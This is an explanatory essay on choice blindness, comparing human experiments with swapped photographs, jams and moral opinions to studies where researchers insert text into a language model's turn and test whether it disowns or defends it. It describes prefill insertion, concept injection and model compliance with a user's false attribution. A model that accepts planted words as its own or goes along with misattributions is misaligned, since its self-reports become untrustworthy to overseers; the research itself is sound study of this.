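# Choice blindness in people and language models that defend words they did not choose

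## The two experiments and what they are asked to show

Choice blindness is the failure to report that an outcome presented as your choice is not what you chose. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden named the effect in 2005. In their experiment, a person picked one of two photographs, was handed the other through a card trick, and often still explained the choice. Researchers have since tested large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, in a comparable way, by writing words into the model's side of a conversation and then asking the model about them. Both kinds of experiment offer evidence about what people and models rely on when they explain what they did.

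### One trial with two photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues told their 120 participants that the study was about choice and facial attractiveness. A trial with a swap, the secret replacement of the chosen option with another, goes as follows.

The experimenter shows the participant two grayscale photographs of women's faces and asks which one she finds more attractive. Depending on her group, she has two seconds, five seconds or as long as she likes. Each photograph hides a second card showing the other face. After she points to one, the experimenter lays the pictures face down and slides her the card hidden behind her choice, while his sleeve covers the picture she pointed to. She sees no face for about two seconds. Then she picks up the card, which shows the woman she turned down, and he immediately asks her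 why she chose this one.

Each participant went through fifteen pairs, with swaps at the seventh, tenth and fourteenth. The experimenter also asked for reasons on three trials without a swap, and participants knew beforehand that they would be asked, but not when, so the question itself did not reveal a swap. *Failure to detect mismatches* used sleight of hand to make the swaps, while *The right face at the wrong place* used a computer. In the computer version, participants dragged a cursor to a face, saw the purportedly chosen face for six seconds, and then answered "Why did you choose this face?" from a menu of features such as eyes, mouth and skin. A menu makes the answers easy to count, but it prevents participants from talking freely, which might have revealed doubt.

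It is odd to ask people why they made a choice they did not make. As Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) point out in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, nobody knows in advance what answering such a question would be like.

### The same position for a language model

In the language model experiment, reported in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models simple either-or questions, such as whether they would choose indie games or blockbuster games. They kept a question only if the model gave the same answer to all seven rewordings of it. If a model always chose indie games, the researchers built a conversation that began with the question, followed by a reply arguing for blockbusters. Another system had written the reply, but it was labelled as the model's. A user message then asked the model for its one final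 answer. In a separate follow-up, the researchers asked whether any of the earlier assistant text came from somebody else, and the model could answer only "me" or "not me".

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed a model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be a random word such as "bread". He then asked the model, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

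Inserted text, or a prefill, is text that someone else writes into a model's turn. It can be a whole past reply, as in the games example, or only the beginning of one. Wang and colleagues also inserted about the first 25 words of an answer, cut off mid-sentence, and in another variant, part of the reasoning that precedes an answer. The model then had to continue from there.

### How a model writes, and how it rereads

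A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network takes the tokens so far, called the context, and computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. A small program then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the context. This repeats until the reply ends. A chat is one such context, with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Developers train the model to produce the assistant's turns, so for the model "what I said earlier" amounts to the tokens between the markers of an assistant turn.

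At each layer of the network, every token receives a key and a value, both lists of numbers. When the network processes a new token, it compares that token's query (a third list) with the keys of all earlier tokens and mixes in the values of those that match well. The software stores the keys and values in a cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Later tokens cannot change earlier ones.

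Suppose that after the games question the network gives "Indie" a probability of 0.90 and "Blockbuster" 0.02 (the figures are made up). Sampling would usually produce "Indie", but someone can skip the sampling and type "Blockbuster" into the assistant's turn. The network has no internal flag that marks the token as typed. It passes the token through the same layers, computes a key and a value for it, and uses them to predict the next token, just as it would for a sampled token. Sampling would have produced "Blockbuster" one time in fifty, and the context and the network's internal numbers would then have been the same. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) relies on this in an experiment on secret choices, where runs with the same transcript have the same model state.

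Inserted and sampled tokens can differ in how well they fit the context. The surprise of a token *w* is −log *p*(*w*), where *p*(*w*) is the probability the network gave it. With natural logarithms, "Indie" has a surprise of about 0.1 and "Blockbuster" about 3.9. When a model samples its own text, the expected surprise at each step equals the entropy of the distribution, *H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*), summed over the whole vocabulary. G. and Lindsey (2026) use this as their baseline in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They hold a context fixed, append a single token of known probability, and measure how the next distribution changes. Text written by someone else tends to have a higher surprise than the baseline. Any evidence the network has of an insertion is therefore a matter of degree. One unlikely token could have been sampled, but a long run of them hardly could, and an insertion that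 matches what the model would have written leaves no sign.

### Who can insert text today

A person typing into a chat window normally writes only the user's turns, but a developer can also write the assistant's. *Create a Message*, Anthropic's reference page for the interface developers use to reach the Claude models, explains that the developer supplies the earlier turns of the conversation with each request, including the assistant's. A request may also end in an unfinished assistant turn, which the model then continues. Anthropic uses the word "prefill" only for this second practice and no longer allows it on some recent models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 return an error if a request ends this way.

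Experimenters can still rewrite a model's whole past replies, but since August 2026 there has been a restriction on some Claude models. Claude models may reason before they answer, and the developer receives that reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks" to send back with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the interface now checks that nothing before such a block has changed. The rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened from 31 August 2026 on four other models. A developer who has edited an earlier message gets an error unless she chooses to drop the affected blocks. Anthropic wants to stop competitors from extracting the reasoning to train their own models. An experimenter can therefore rewrite an earlier answer, but she cannot also keep the reasoning that the model produced after it.

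Who stores the conversation is also starting to change. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) announce a trial option, dated 2 November, in which the company's server stores the conversation and the developer sends only new messages. A stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request.

Other companies' models are often more permissive. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted inserted text through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers. Anyone who runs a model on their own machines, as researchers do with Meta's Llama models, can choose every token in its context.

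### Deed, record and trace

In the face trial, the deed is the choice the participant actually made when she pointed at one photograph. The record is the evidence of the deed that is available later, in this case the card in her hand. The trace is what the deed or its preparation left inside her, such as a memory of the face she looked at. The swap falsifies the record but doesn't change the deed or directly affect the trace.

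For the model, the record is the text of the conversation, and the trace is the stored activations, chiefly the cached keys and values. The deed is harder to identify because, in the games example, the model made no choice in that conversation; someone else wrote one for it. The researchers have its answers from other conversations, which give them good grounds for saying what it would have chosen, but that is not quite the same as a choice. In a closer copy of the card trick, the model would answer "indie" and the researchers would overwrite that answer before the next request.

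Even that copy would be imperfect. The participant's memory does not depend on the card, so it can survive the exchange and contradict it, but a model's trace of its answer is computed from the record. Once someone has replaced "indie" with "blockbuster", the network computes its keys and values for that turn from the new word, and no trace remains that "indie" was sampled. Preparation for the answer can survive, because the question comes before the altered word and its keys and values stay the same. If the network had already settled on indie games while processing the question, later tokens could still retrieve that choice from those keys and values. G. and Lindsey argue that models trained as assistants do settle on a topic this early when a prompt leaves the topic open.

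### Four claims about oneself

The questions in these experiments call for different self-attributions, that is, different claims about oneself:

- I did it: "I picked this photograph."
- I meant it: "I said 'bread' on purpose."
- I did it because: "I chose her for her eyes."
- I stand by it: "Blockbuster games are still my answer."

A person can accept one of the claims "I did it", "I meant it" and "I stand by it" without accepting the others. After a slip of the tongue, a speaker will admit to saying the word but deny having meant it. A politician can stand by a speech that an aide wrote. An experimenter who asks "why this one?" assumes that the participant picked the card, so she can give a reason without considering whether she did. Lindsey's question about an accident concerns "I meant it", the choice between "me" and "not me" concerns "I did it", and the request for a final answer concerns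 "I stand by it".

Wang and colleagues score detection and resistance separately. Detection here means saying that somebody swapped a choice or inserted a text, either at once (concurrent detection) or only under later questioning (retrospective detection). Resistance means returning to one's original position, whether or not one reports the swap or insertion. A model can say it didn't write the blockbuster reply but keep defending blockbusters, or it can return to indie games while still claiming the reply as its own.

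An explanation that begins "I did it because" can be sincere and fluent and still have no basis, which psychologists call confabulation. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that teaches lay readers how language models work, has a quiz item about a model that explains its previous answer. The option marked as correct describes the explanation as generated text, predicted like any other answer and "not read off a record of the model's internal steps". That is a sensible default, and experiments like Lindsey's can test whether it holds for every self-attribution a model makes.

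### The hypothesis

The experiments test the claim that self-attribution depends on the record of a choice rather than on the choice itself. This is hard to test in everyday life because the record and the choice nearly always match. Someone who holds the photograph she picked, and says she picked it, could be relying on either. The experiments therefore use a swap, so that the record no longer matches the choice.

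The claim gains support if changing only the record of what a subject did changes what she says about herself. In the face trial, the clearest sign is a reason that fits only the card in her hand, as when a participant who pointed at a blonde woman says she liked the dark hair. The claim loses support if she says she did not choose this face, or if she gives a reason that fits only the face she chose, for example by praising a smile while holding a solemn portrait. Johansson and colleagues sorted the reports from swapped trials along these lines in 2005. Many remarks, such as praise for a nice nose, fit both faces and are not evidence either way. Silence about the swap is weaker evidence than it seems, because a participant may have noticed and kept quiet out of politeness.

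Some experiments on models test something different. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a model chooses between two responses, and the user then congratulates it on having preferred the other one. The user misattributes a choice to the model, but the context still correctly records what the model chose. A model that goes along with the user contradicts both its choice and the record of it, so its compliance is no evidence that models rely on the record to determine what they chose.

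For inserted text, the obvious evidence against the claim would be a model that disowns the insertion. Lindsey describes two ways a model could do this. It could work out from the text alone what it would have said, or it could consult the internal states it had before the inserted word. The first way requires only the transcript, and any attentive reader of it might find "bread" a strange reply. Psychologists faced the same problem, and Johansson and colleagues recount the remedy that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson proposed in 1977, which was to compare people's accounts of their own behaviour with the guesses of observers who have only a description of the situation. If the observers do as well, the comparison doesn't show that the people had a private source of information. The equivalent here is to compare the model with a second model that reads the same transcript.

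A sharper test leaves the text unchanged and alters only the trace. Lindsey does this by concept injection, adding the activation pattern for a concept such as bread to the model's internal state while it processes the sentence before the forced reply. If the model then says it meant "bread", where it would otherwise have called the word an accident, its self-attribution depends on something besides the record. But the model never chose "bread", so that claim would depend on a trace the experimenter planted rather than on an actual choice.

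## Why people do not report a swapped choice

Because a participant who notices a swap may keep quiet about it, detection rates depend partly on how researchers ask, and when.

### The face study

The face study had 120 participants, 70 of them women, with an average age of 26. Johansson and colleagues excluded two participants who noticed a badly performed card trick, which left 354 trials with a swap.

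Besides viewing time, the researchers varied how alike the faces were. They had 15 other people rate pairs from 1 (very dissimilar) to 10 (very similar), and built one set that averaged 5.7 and another that averaged 3.4.

A trial counted as concurrently detected if the participant showed any sign at the time of noticing the swap, such as saying that something had gone wrong with her choice. After the last trial, an interviewer asked what she thought of the experiment, whether she had found anything odd, and whether there was anything strange about the pictures. If she still mentioned nothing, he described an imaginary experiment with swapped faces and asked whether she would notice the swaps. Then he revealed the trick and asked whether she had noticed anything like it. Anyone who said yes went through the pictures she had supposedly chosen and picked out the suspicious ones. A correct pick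 counted as a retrospective detection, or as a "possible" one if she also picked faces that had not been swapped.

Participants caught 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) immediately. Counting every later claim to have noticed, even the doubtful ones, brings the total to at most 26%. The long interview mattered because asking only whether anything was odd would have produced just one later detection. Participants with unlimited time caught more swaps than those given a fixed two or five seconds, and the two fixed times did not differ. The similarity of the faces made no difference either. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, participants immediately caught no more than 27% of swaps.

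A participant who catches one swap starts looking for others, so her later trials are weak evidence of how unsuspecting people behave. When Johansson and colleagues discarded every trial after a participant's first detection, the overall detection rate fell and their other conclusions held. When asked to imagine an experiment in which choices were swapped, 84% of the participants who had noticed nothing said they would have noticed a swap.

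The researchers had already run three smaller versions on a computer. Twenty people who chose between abstract patterns detected 19% of swaps, 22 people who chose between women's faces detected 32%, and 18 people who chose between men's faces detected 37%. Correcting for earlier detections lowers the rates to 20% for women's faces and 29% for men's faces.

### Jam, tea and moral opinions

In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) took the experiment to a supermarket in Lund. They posed as consultants checking the quality of the store's jam and tea, and 180 shoppers took part. Each shopper compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell, with a swap in only one of the two comparisons. Each jar was two jars glued bottom to bottom, with a lid at either end and a different product in each half. When the experimenters swapped the jams, the shopper tasted and rated each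 one, and after each tasting one experimenter talked to her while the other screwed the lid back on and turned the jar over. She then said which jam she preferred, tasted it again and explained her choice, but the second spoonful came from the jam she had turned down.

The pairs ranged from fairly similar (blackcurrant and blueberry jam) to very different (cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or teas that smelled of mango and of Pernod, an aniseed spirit). Shoppers objected at once to 14.4% of the jam swaps and 13.8% of the tea swaps, and afterwards claimed to have noticed another 6.2% and 6.9%. Hall and colleagues also counted "sensory-change" detections, where a shopper said the sample was stronger or sweeter the second time but did not suspect a different product, which brought the totals to 33.3% and 32.2%. Those shoppers never said that anything had gone wrong with their choice, so the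 total without them, about 21%, is the fairer figure to compare with the face study's.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) reversed moral statements that people had already rated. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave each a clipboard with twelve statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail to fight terrorism. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When a participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off. When she turned back to the page, those statements had the opposite meaning, but her ratings were unchanged.

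She then read three of her answers aloud, two of them reversed. The experimenter summed up each one ("so you do agree that...?") and asked her to explain it. The researchers left out ratings at the midpoint, because a reversal doesn't change a neutral answer.

| Swapped item | Detected at once | Detected at once or later |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 13% | at most 26% |
| Jam | 14.4% | 20.6% (33.3% with sensory changes) |
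| Tea | 13.8% | 20.7% (32.2% with sensory changes) |
| Moral principles | 33.8% | 44.4% |
| Current moral issues | 48.6% | 50.0% |

Counted by person, 69% of the survey participants let at least one of the two reversals pass.

People caught many more reversed opinions than swapped faces, but no single experiment compared the two, so any explanation is tentative. The survey participant read the reversed statement aloud and then heard the experimenter repeat her supposed view, so she could hardly avoid taking it in. She had probably also held an opinion on e-mail surveillance before that day, whereas the participant in the face study had first seen the two women a few seconds earlier. In *Aligning to Illusions*, people who compared unfamiliar chatbot answers caught only 9% of the swaps, so familiarity may matter more than whether the choice involves words.

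Objecting was also easier in the survey, because ticking the wrong box is a common mistake, whereas it is much stranger to say that a photograph has changed on its way across the table. Participants who corrected a reversed answer said things like "I must have misread", and almost none suspected that the sheet had been altered. The scoring was more generous too, since participants who simply moved their rating back to its original position counted as having detected the change, although strictly speaking this shows resistance rather than detection.

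### Forgetting

Participants may accept the wrong photograph because they have forgotten which one they chose. In the face study, they would have had to forget within about two seconds. Johansson and colleagues found forgetting that quickly hard to reconcile with the usual view that intentions guide what people do.

Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, tested the idea directly. They asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic they found each of twenty women's faces, from 1 to 10. The computer then showed each face again with its rating, and for ten of the faces participants had to type a reason. In three of those ten cases the computer had moved the rating by three points. Participants noticed 40.5% of these changes. (The abstract gives nearly 41% as the share they missed, but the results section and its table make clear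 that it is the share they caught.)

After some filler questionnaires, the researchers told participants that some ratings had been altered, without saying which, and asked them to recall their original ratings of the ten faces. Participants recalled their original rating exactly for 46.2% of the altered ratings and 45.8% of the unaltered ones. For the changes they had missed, they gave the original rating exactly in 42.7% of cases, against 52.3% for the changes they had caught, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They gave the altered rating in only 2.7% of cases. If an answer within one point counts as a match, 84.5% of answers matched the original rating and 9.5% matched the altered one.

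These results show that people can miss a change without forgetting their answer, so memory loss is not necessary for choice blindness. (The paper's title says "not sufficient", which is a different claim.) The alteration did affect memory, though. Recalled ratings differed from the originals by an average of 0.53 points for altered faces and 0.27 for the others, and the ratings for altered faces had shifted in the direction of the alteration.

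Sagana and colleagues discuss a weakness in their experiment. Participants had the faces in front of them again, so they may have rated them afresh instead of remembering their first ratings. The researchers reply that in earlier studies, people who chose again drifted towards the option they had been given, which hardly happened here. This is some evidence for memory, but a person with steady tastes would give much the same rating twice even without remembering the first. The safest conclusion is that most participants who missed a change could still produce their original answer, either from memory or by reacting to the face in the same way.

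### Inattention

Two experiments give evidence against another possible explanation, that participants paid too little attention to tell the options apart. In the computer version with men's faces, Johansson and colleagues tracked participants' eyes and found that they looked at the pictures both while choosing and while explaining. In the supermarket, shoppers who had missed a swap found the two products just as easy to tell apart as shoppers who had received what they chose. Both groups together averaged 7.3 for jam and 8.0 for tea on a ten-point scale of ease.

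Attention still makes some difference. Unlimited viewing time raised detection of swapped faces, and shoppers caught more swaps in the most different pair of each product than in the most similar pair. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) gave people more time to look at the result of their choice. In their first experiment, 41 participants chose between colour photographs in 30 pairs on a computer, and eight of their choices were swapped. The photograph they had supposedly chosen stayed on the screen for five seconds before they had to explain the choice. Participants objected to 56.4% of the swaps, compared with 13% in the original face study.

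Part of that increase comes from repetition. Only 10 of the 41 participants objected to the first swap, and objections became more common with later swaps. The use of a computer may also contribute, since it is easier to believe that a computer has shown the wrong picture than that a card has changed in someone's hand.

Participants may also miss the swap because they hold both pictures in mind but never compare them. This is one of several explanations proposed for change blindness, the failure to notice a change in a scene when something briefly interrupts the view. If it applies to the face study, a participant could remember her choice and still give reasons for choosing the photograph she had rejected.

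People may check whether their action went as planned rather than whether they got the face they chose. In *The right face at the wrong place*, participants confidently rejected the face they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect movement. In the card trick, the card comes from where the participant pointed, so her action appears to have worked and she has little reason to check the face as well.

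### Low stakes and weak preferences

Shoppers may miss a swap because getting the wrong jam matters little to them. Hall and colleagues promised half the shoppers the product they chose as a gift, expecting them to pay closer attention. The gift made no difference for jam, and for tea, shoppers promised a gift detected fewer swaps (19.6%) than those without one (46.3%). The researchers suspect that shoppers without a gift claimed to have noticed more than they had, though they also consider that a gift might make people less willing to complain. Either explanation should also apply to jam, so the tea result is hard to interpret.

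Other attempts to raise the stakes have also had little effect. Grassi and colleagues asked participants to guess which photograph had scored higher in a competition, and told half of them that correct answers would improve their chances in a raffle for 50-euro vouchers. The offer had no clear effect on reporting, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a large one, and participants without the offer already rated their motivation at 5.6 out of 7. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 adolescents detected 11.1% of swaps at once when the choice was highly relevant to them and 9.5% when it was not. When asked later, they reported 57.8% and 54.8%, respectively.

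The strength of the preference seems to matter more. In the moral survey, people were more likely to catch a reversal the more strongly they had agreed or disagreed with the statement, but they still missed 31.4% of reversals when their original answer was at either end of the scale. Their chance of catching a reversal did not depend on how strong they considered their moral convictions in general.

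In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in Argentina shortly before the 2015 presidential election. In their online version, people marked how far they agreed with twelve political statements. The website then showed them four of their answers again, with two moved to the opposite side of the scale, and asked whether they wanted to change anything. People with weak views asked to change about a quarter of the altered answers, and the rate was more than 40 percentage points higher among people with the strongest views. The researchers call a request to change an altered answer detection, although it too measures resistance. People also asked to change about 7% of the unaltered answers.

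In both studies, stronger opinions also underwent larger changes, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Reversing a statement turns a rating of 9 into a 1 but a 6 only into a 4. Hall and colleagues point this out about their survey, and the Argentine website had the same flaw because it moved every altered answer to a fixed point just across the middle. The photographs used by Grassi and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because the swap replaced the whole picture however sure the participant was. The odds that she would object rose by about half with each additional point of confidence on a nine-point scale. People may feel surer when the two photographs differ more, but differences in how beautiful other people had found them did not predict who objected. Weak preferences therefore explain some of the failures to object, but they can't explain all of them, because many people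 did not object when their most extreme answers were reversed.

### Politeness and trust

A participant may also notice that she has the wrong photograph but say nothing to avoid embarrassing the experimenter. Hall and colleagues argue against this explanation in the tasting study. Shoppers are used to a second spoonful tasting a little different, so it isn't rude to mention it. The researchers also explained the trick before asking a final time whether anyone had noticed. By then "yes" was the more flattering answer, so the question should have encouraged people to claim falsely that they had noticed. Many participants reacted to the explanation with surprise or even disbelief. In the moral survey, the researchers also said that they had no political agenda and would not judge anyone's opinions.

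These are good reasons to doubt that most participants were pretending. But a participant who was surprised to learn about the double-ended jar could still have felt earlier that something was wrong with the jam.

Grassi and colleagues asked participants why they had not reported swaps, and allowed more than one reason. Of the 13 answers from people who had objected at least once, 11 mentioned pressing the wrong key and 7 mentioned an error in the experiment. Nine of the ten participants who never objected said they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One participant was audibly surprised by the first two swaps and then explained the photographs as if she had chosen them.

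These participants trusted the procedure more than themselves, and people who do speak up often reason in the same way. Rieznik and colleagues also ran a face-to-face version with 56 people in Buenos Aires, in which trained magicians swapped the completed questionnaire for a forged one. Participants noticed something wrong in 40% of the altered answers they had to justify, but they attributed every discrepancy to their own mistake and none suspected a trick.

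A participant who thinks "I must have pressed the wrong key" fits the claim that self-attribution follows the record, because she accepts the record over her own memory. But she still has the memory. She has decided that a slip of the finger is more likely than a computer changing her answer, which is nearly always true outside a psychology experiment.

### Noticing without saying so

Grassi and colleagues argue that most people who seem blind to their choices have noticed the swap and do not report it. After explaining the experiment, they gave participants a sheet with all the pairs and asked which ones had been swapped. Participants identified 84% of the swapped pairs and wrongly picked about 3% of the others. They identified 83% of the swaps they had not objected to, and the ten people who had never objected did as well as everyone else.

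This shows that the participants still had some memory of their choices, but it doesn't show whether they noticed the swaps at the time. Someone who remembers choosing the lake and later giving reasons for choosing the mountain may connect the two memories only after she hears about the trick, and then work out that this pair was swapped.

Their answers to an earlier question are better evidence. Before revealing the swaps, the experimenters asked participants whether they had noticed anything special about the experiment, and 30 of the 41 mentioned that their selections had changed. Only four didn't mention it, and the other seven had no recorded answer. In this experiment, then, participants often chose not to report swaps they had noticed. The same can't be assumed for the original face study, where almost no one mentioned a change when asked a similar question, but that study used three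 swaps instead of eight and a far more convincing trick.

Grassi and colleagues also measured pupils, which widen with surprise and arousal. They had usable recordings from 35 participants, covering the five seconds before each explanation. Compared with trials without a swap, pupils were wider by 0.65 standardized units when the participant went on to object, and by 0.53 when she said nothing but later identified the pair. When she neither objected nor identified it, the difference was 0.25 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.61), based on 16 trials from 11 people. Grassi and colleagues claim in their abstract that pupils widened on all swapped trials, reported or not, but they have too little data to establish this for swaps that participants neither objected to nor later identified.

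The researchers could use pupil size to tell swapped from unswapped trials 65.5% of the time, but they could not tell at all which swaps a participant would report. This fits their view that people who object and people who stay silent react to the picture in much the same way. However, a pupil can widen without the person being aware of a mismatch. Also, the unswapped trials always showed a photograph the participant had chosen, so some of the difference could come from looking at a picture they liked less. Showing participants their rejected picture and telling them it was the one they rejected would help to rule this out.

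Rieznik and colleagues looked for a similar sign in people's confidence. On their website, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100 just before they got the chance to change an answer. The average rating was 74.2 for altered answers that people kept, and 80.4 for unaltered answers with a similar level of agreement. They call this "unconscious detection of self-deception" and suggest that some process in the brain monitors our explanations without our awareness.

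A simpler explanation would also fit. Someone who opposes a policy and reads that she mildly supports it may feel unsure about that answer because it conflicts with her current view, even if she doesn't remember what she marked a few minutes earlier. Some people may also have noticed the change and not bothered to correct it.

In the tasting study, by contrast, shoppers who missed a swap were as confident as those who had received what they chose. The two findings need not conflict. A drop like the Argentine one would be about 0.6 points on the supermarket study's ten-point scale, where ratings had a standard deviation of over 2. With about 140 ratings for each product, Hall and colleagues would more likely than not have missed an effect of that size. The website collected more than 2,500 ratings of altered answers that people left unchanged.

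### Telling the silent cases apart

An "undetected" score can therefore cover three states. The participant may have no memory trace of what she chose. She may have a trace that never leads her to think or say anything is wrong. Or she may know that this is not her choice and not say so.

A memory test can tell the first state from the other two if every participant takes it. Sagana and colleagues tested everyone, as did Grassi and colleagues, in whose study only 7% of the swaps were neither reported nor identified later. In the original face study, only participants who claimed to have noticed something went back through the pictures. Roughly three quarters of the swaps in that study went unreported. In those cases, some participants may have forgotten their choice and others may have remembered it, but the published scores don't show which.

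Pupil size and confidence ratings could change whether a participant registered a trace of the swap without reporting it or deliberately stayed silent, so they can't distinguish the two. To do that, researchers have to find out what the participant thought before anyone told her about the swap. An open question at the end of the session works fairly well, and remarks she makes during the session work even better. In *Aligning to Illusions*, nine participants objected to none of their swaps but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so at least some of their silence was probably deliberate.

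Asking participants after every trial whether this was the picture they had chosen would be more direct. Johansson and colleagues expected this to produce more detections, but it would also put people on their guard, and they wanted to know what people do when they have no reason to be. They had "no doubt" that most participants would have seen the swap immediately if the experiment had been presented as a test of whether people can spot one.

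## Reasons given for a choice that was not made

Participants who did not object to a swap usually explained the substituted choice as if it were their own, and some of their reasons fitted only the option they had turned down. Such explanations are confabulations, and some psychologists suspect that people come up with reasons for their real choices in the same way.

### What counts as confabulation

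In its narrow, clinical sense, confabulation is a symptom. Johansson and colleagues, citing William Hirstein's *Brain Fiction* (2005), give the examples of split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain, and people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. These patients give explanations so far removed from everyday reality that anyone can check the facts and see that they are implausible.

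In the broad sense, a person confabulates if she sincerely gives an ill-grounded explanation without realizing that it is ill-grounded. Philosophers including Hirstein and Lisa Bortolotti use the word in roughly this way. Healthy people can confabulate in this sense, and the explanation may turn out to be true. *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024) uses a slightly stricter definition, under which the explanation must be plausible but inaccurate.

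The clinical and the broad sense don't always apply to the same case. In a commentary on the 2006 paper by Johansson and colleagues, James Moore and Patrick Haggard describe a patient with damaged frontal lobes who peeled and ate an apple that the examiner had left on the desk. He wasn't particularly hungry and thought the apple belonged to the examiner. When asked why he was eating it, he said, "Because it is here." Moore and Haggard count this as a rationalization after the fact. But his condition makes people use whatever objects are in front of them, so his explanation was close to the truth and not obviously ill-grounded, even though his behaviour was abnormal.

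The broad sense suits choice blindness better, because the participants are healthy and their reasons sound sensible. It also separates confabulation from three things that look like it:

- A liar believes that what she says is false. A participant who notices the wrong face and politely invents a reason is lying, however harmlessly.
- Someone who guesses knows that she is guessing, and will usually say so if asked.
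- Someone who makes an honest error has good grounds for a belief that happens to be false.

A single answer can contain both an honest error and a confabulation. When a participant looks at the swapped card and says "I picked this one", she is wrong, but she has good evidence, since the experimenter has just handed it to her as her choice. She may then add "because of her eyes". If she took that reason from the card, it is a confabulation, because the card shows what the eyes of the woman pictured look like but is not evidence of why the participant made her choice.

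### The stockings

The claim that healthy people infer their reasons instead of knowing them through introspection goes back to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In their best-known experiment, they asked people in a department store to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. According to the summary in *Aligning to Illusions*, people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people cited nonexistent differences between the stockings instead.

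Nisbett and Wilson concluded that "there may be little or no direct access to higher order cognitive processes". On their view, people who are asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly make someone act as they did, using beliefs they share with their culture or theories of their own. The explanations they give are often sensible and sometimes correct.

The stocking experiment has two weaknesses as evidence for this. Position explains why the group favoured the right-hand side, but not why any particular person chose as she did. If position had made no difference, about a quarter of the people would still have picked the rightmost pair. The task was also unusual, as Johansson and colleagues point out. Shoppers normally choose between products that differ, and people who expect a difference may well think they see one.

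The comparison with outside observers that Nisbett and Wilson proposed did not settle the matter either. The psychologist Peter White wrote in 1987 that researchers could hardly establish how much a report relied on "introspective access", and that access and accuracy need not go together. Someone may guess correctly without access, or have access and describe poorly what she finds.

Choice blindness experiments avoid part of this problem. Nisbett and Wilson had to know what had caused a choice before they could call an explanation wrong. An experimenter who swaps the options only has to know which one the person chose.

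### Comparing the two sets of reasons

In 2005, Johansson and colleagues had the emotion, detail and certainty in participants' reasons scored by raters who didn't know which trials were swapped. They found no difference between swapped and unswapped trials on any of the three, although they had expected lower scores when participants explained choosing a face they had rejected.

A year later, Johansson and colleagues collected a new set of reasons and analysed them with a much longer list of measures. Eighty people followed much the same procedure as in 2005, with four seconds for each choice. After discarding the detected swaps (27.5%) and some unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 reasons from ordinary trials and 163 from swapped ones. In half the study, people gave short answers, averaging 20 words. In the other half, the experimenter kept them talking for up to a minute by nodding,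 smiling and asking "what else did you think of?", and the answers averaged 97 words.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured | Difference on swapped trials |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Hedges such as "perhaps", pauses, laughter | None |
| Detail | Number of words, rare words, nouns, share of the answer that was about the choice | Fewer nouns in long answers |
| Emotion | Positive and negative adjectives | Fewer positive adjectives in long answers |
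| Signs of lying | Use of "I" and "she", negative adjectives | None |
| Complexity | Word length, variety of words, tense | None |

In the long answers, nouns made up 8.9% of the words on ordinary trials and 7.8% on swapped trials, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Both differences were in the expected direction, but neither appeared in the answers from 2005. The researchers compared more than 30 measures, so a few were likely to differ by chance, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for this. They reached much the same conclusion using latent semantic analysis, which represents a text's meaning based on how words occur together in a large body of writing.

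They admit that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. But they had predicted "huge differences", and their methods did detect more than twenty significant differences between men's and women's answers.

When comparing the reasons people gave on swapped and ordinary trials, the researchers treated each answer as independent, although one person could give up to six. This method makes differences between groups of people look more certain than they are. It makes differences between swapped and ordinary trials look less certain, because the same people gave both kinds of answer and each person's way of talking adds noise that a comparison within each person would have removed. The two sets of reasons are certainly similar, but the study could have missed a modest difference.

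More recent work did find a difference between the reasons people give on swapped and unswapped trials. *Mind the Body* (Mouratidou, 2025) analysed people's speech, gestures and other bodily expressions in choice experiments with swaps. Their language expressed different degrees of investment in the choice on the two kinds of trial. Whether the two sets of reasons look alike therefore depends partly on what researchers look for.

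### Reasons for preferring a chatbot's answer

Comparing averages doesn't reveal where any single reason came from. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu tried to trace each reason to its source, using texts instead of faces. The task copied a common kind of paid work, in which people choose the better of two chatbot responses and the company uses their choices to adjust the model.

Wu recruited 50 people online, who each judged 20 pairs of responses. After some of the choices, a new page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written justification. For each person, four of these pages instead showed the response they had rejected. It had no label such as A or B, and the other response was no longer visible. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. They wrote as much about the swapped responses as about the ones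 they had chosen, and took about as long.

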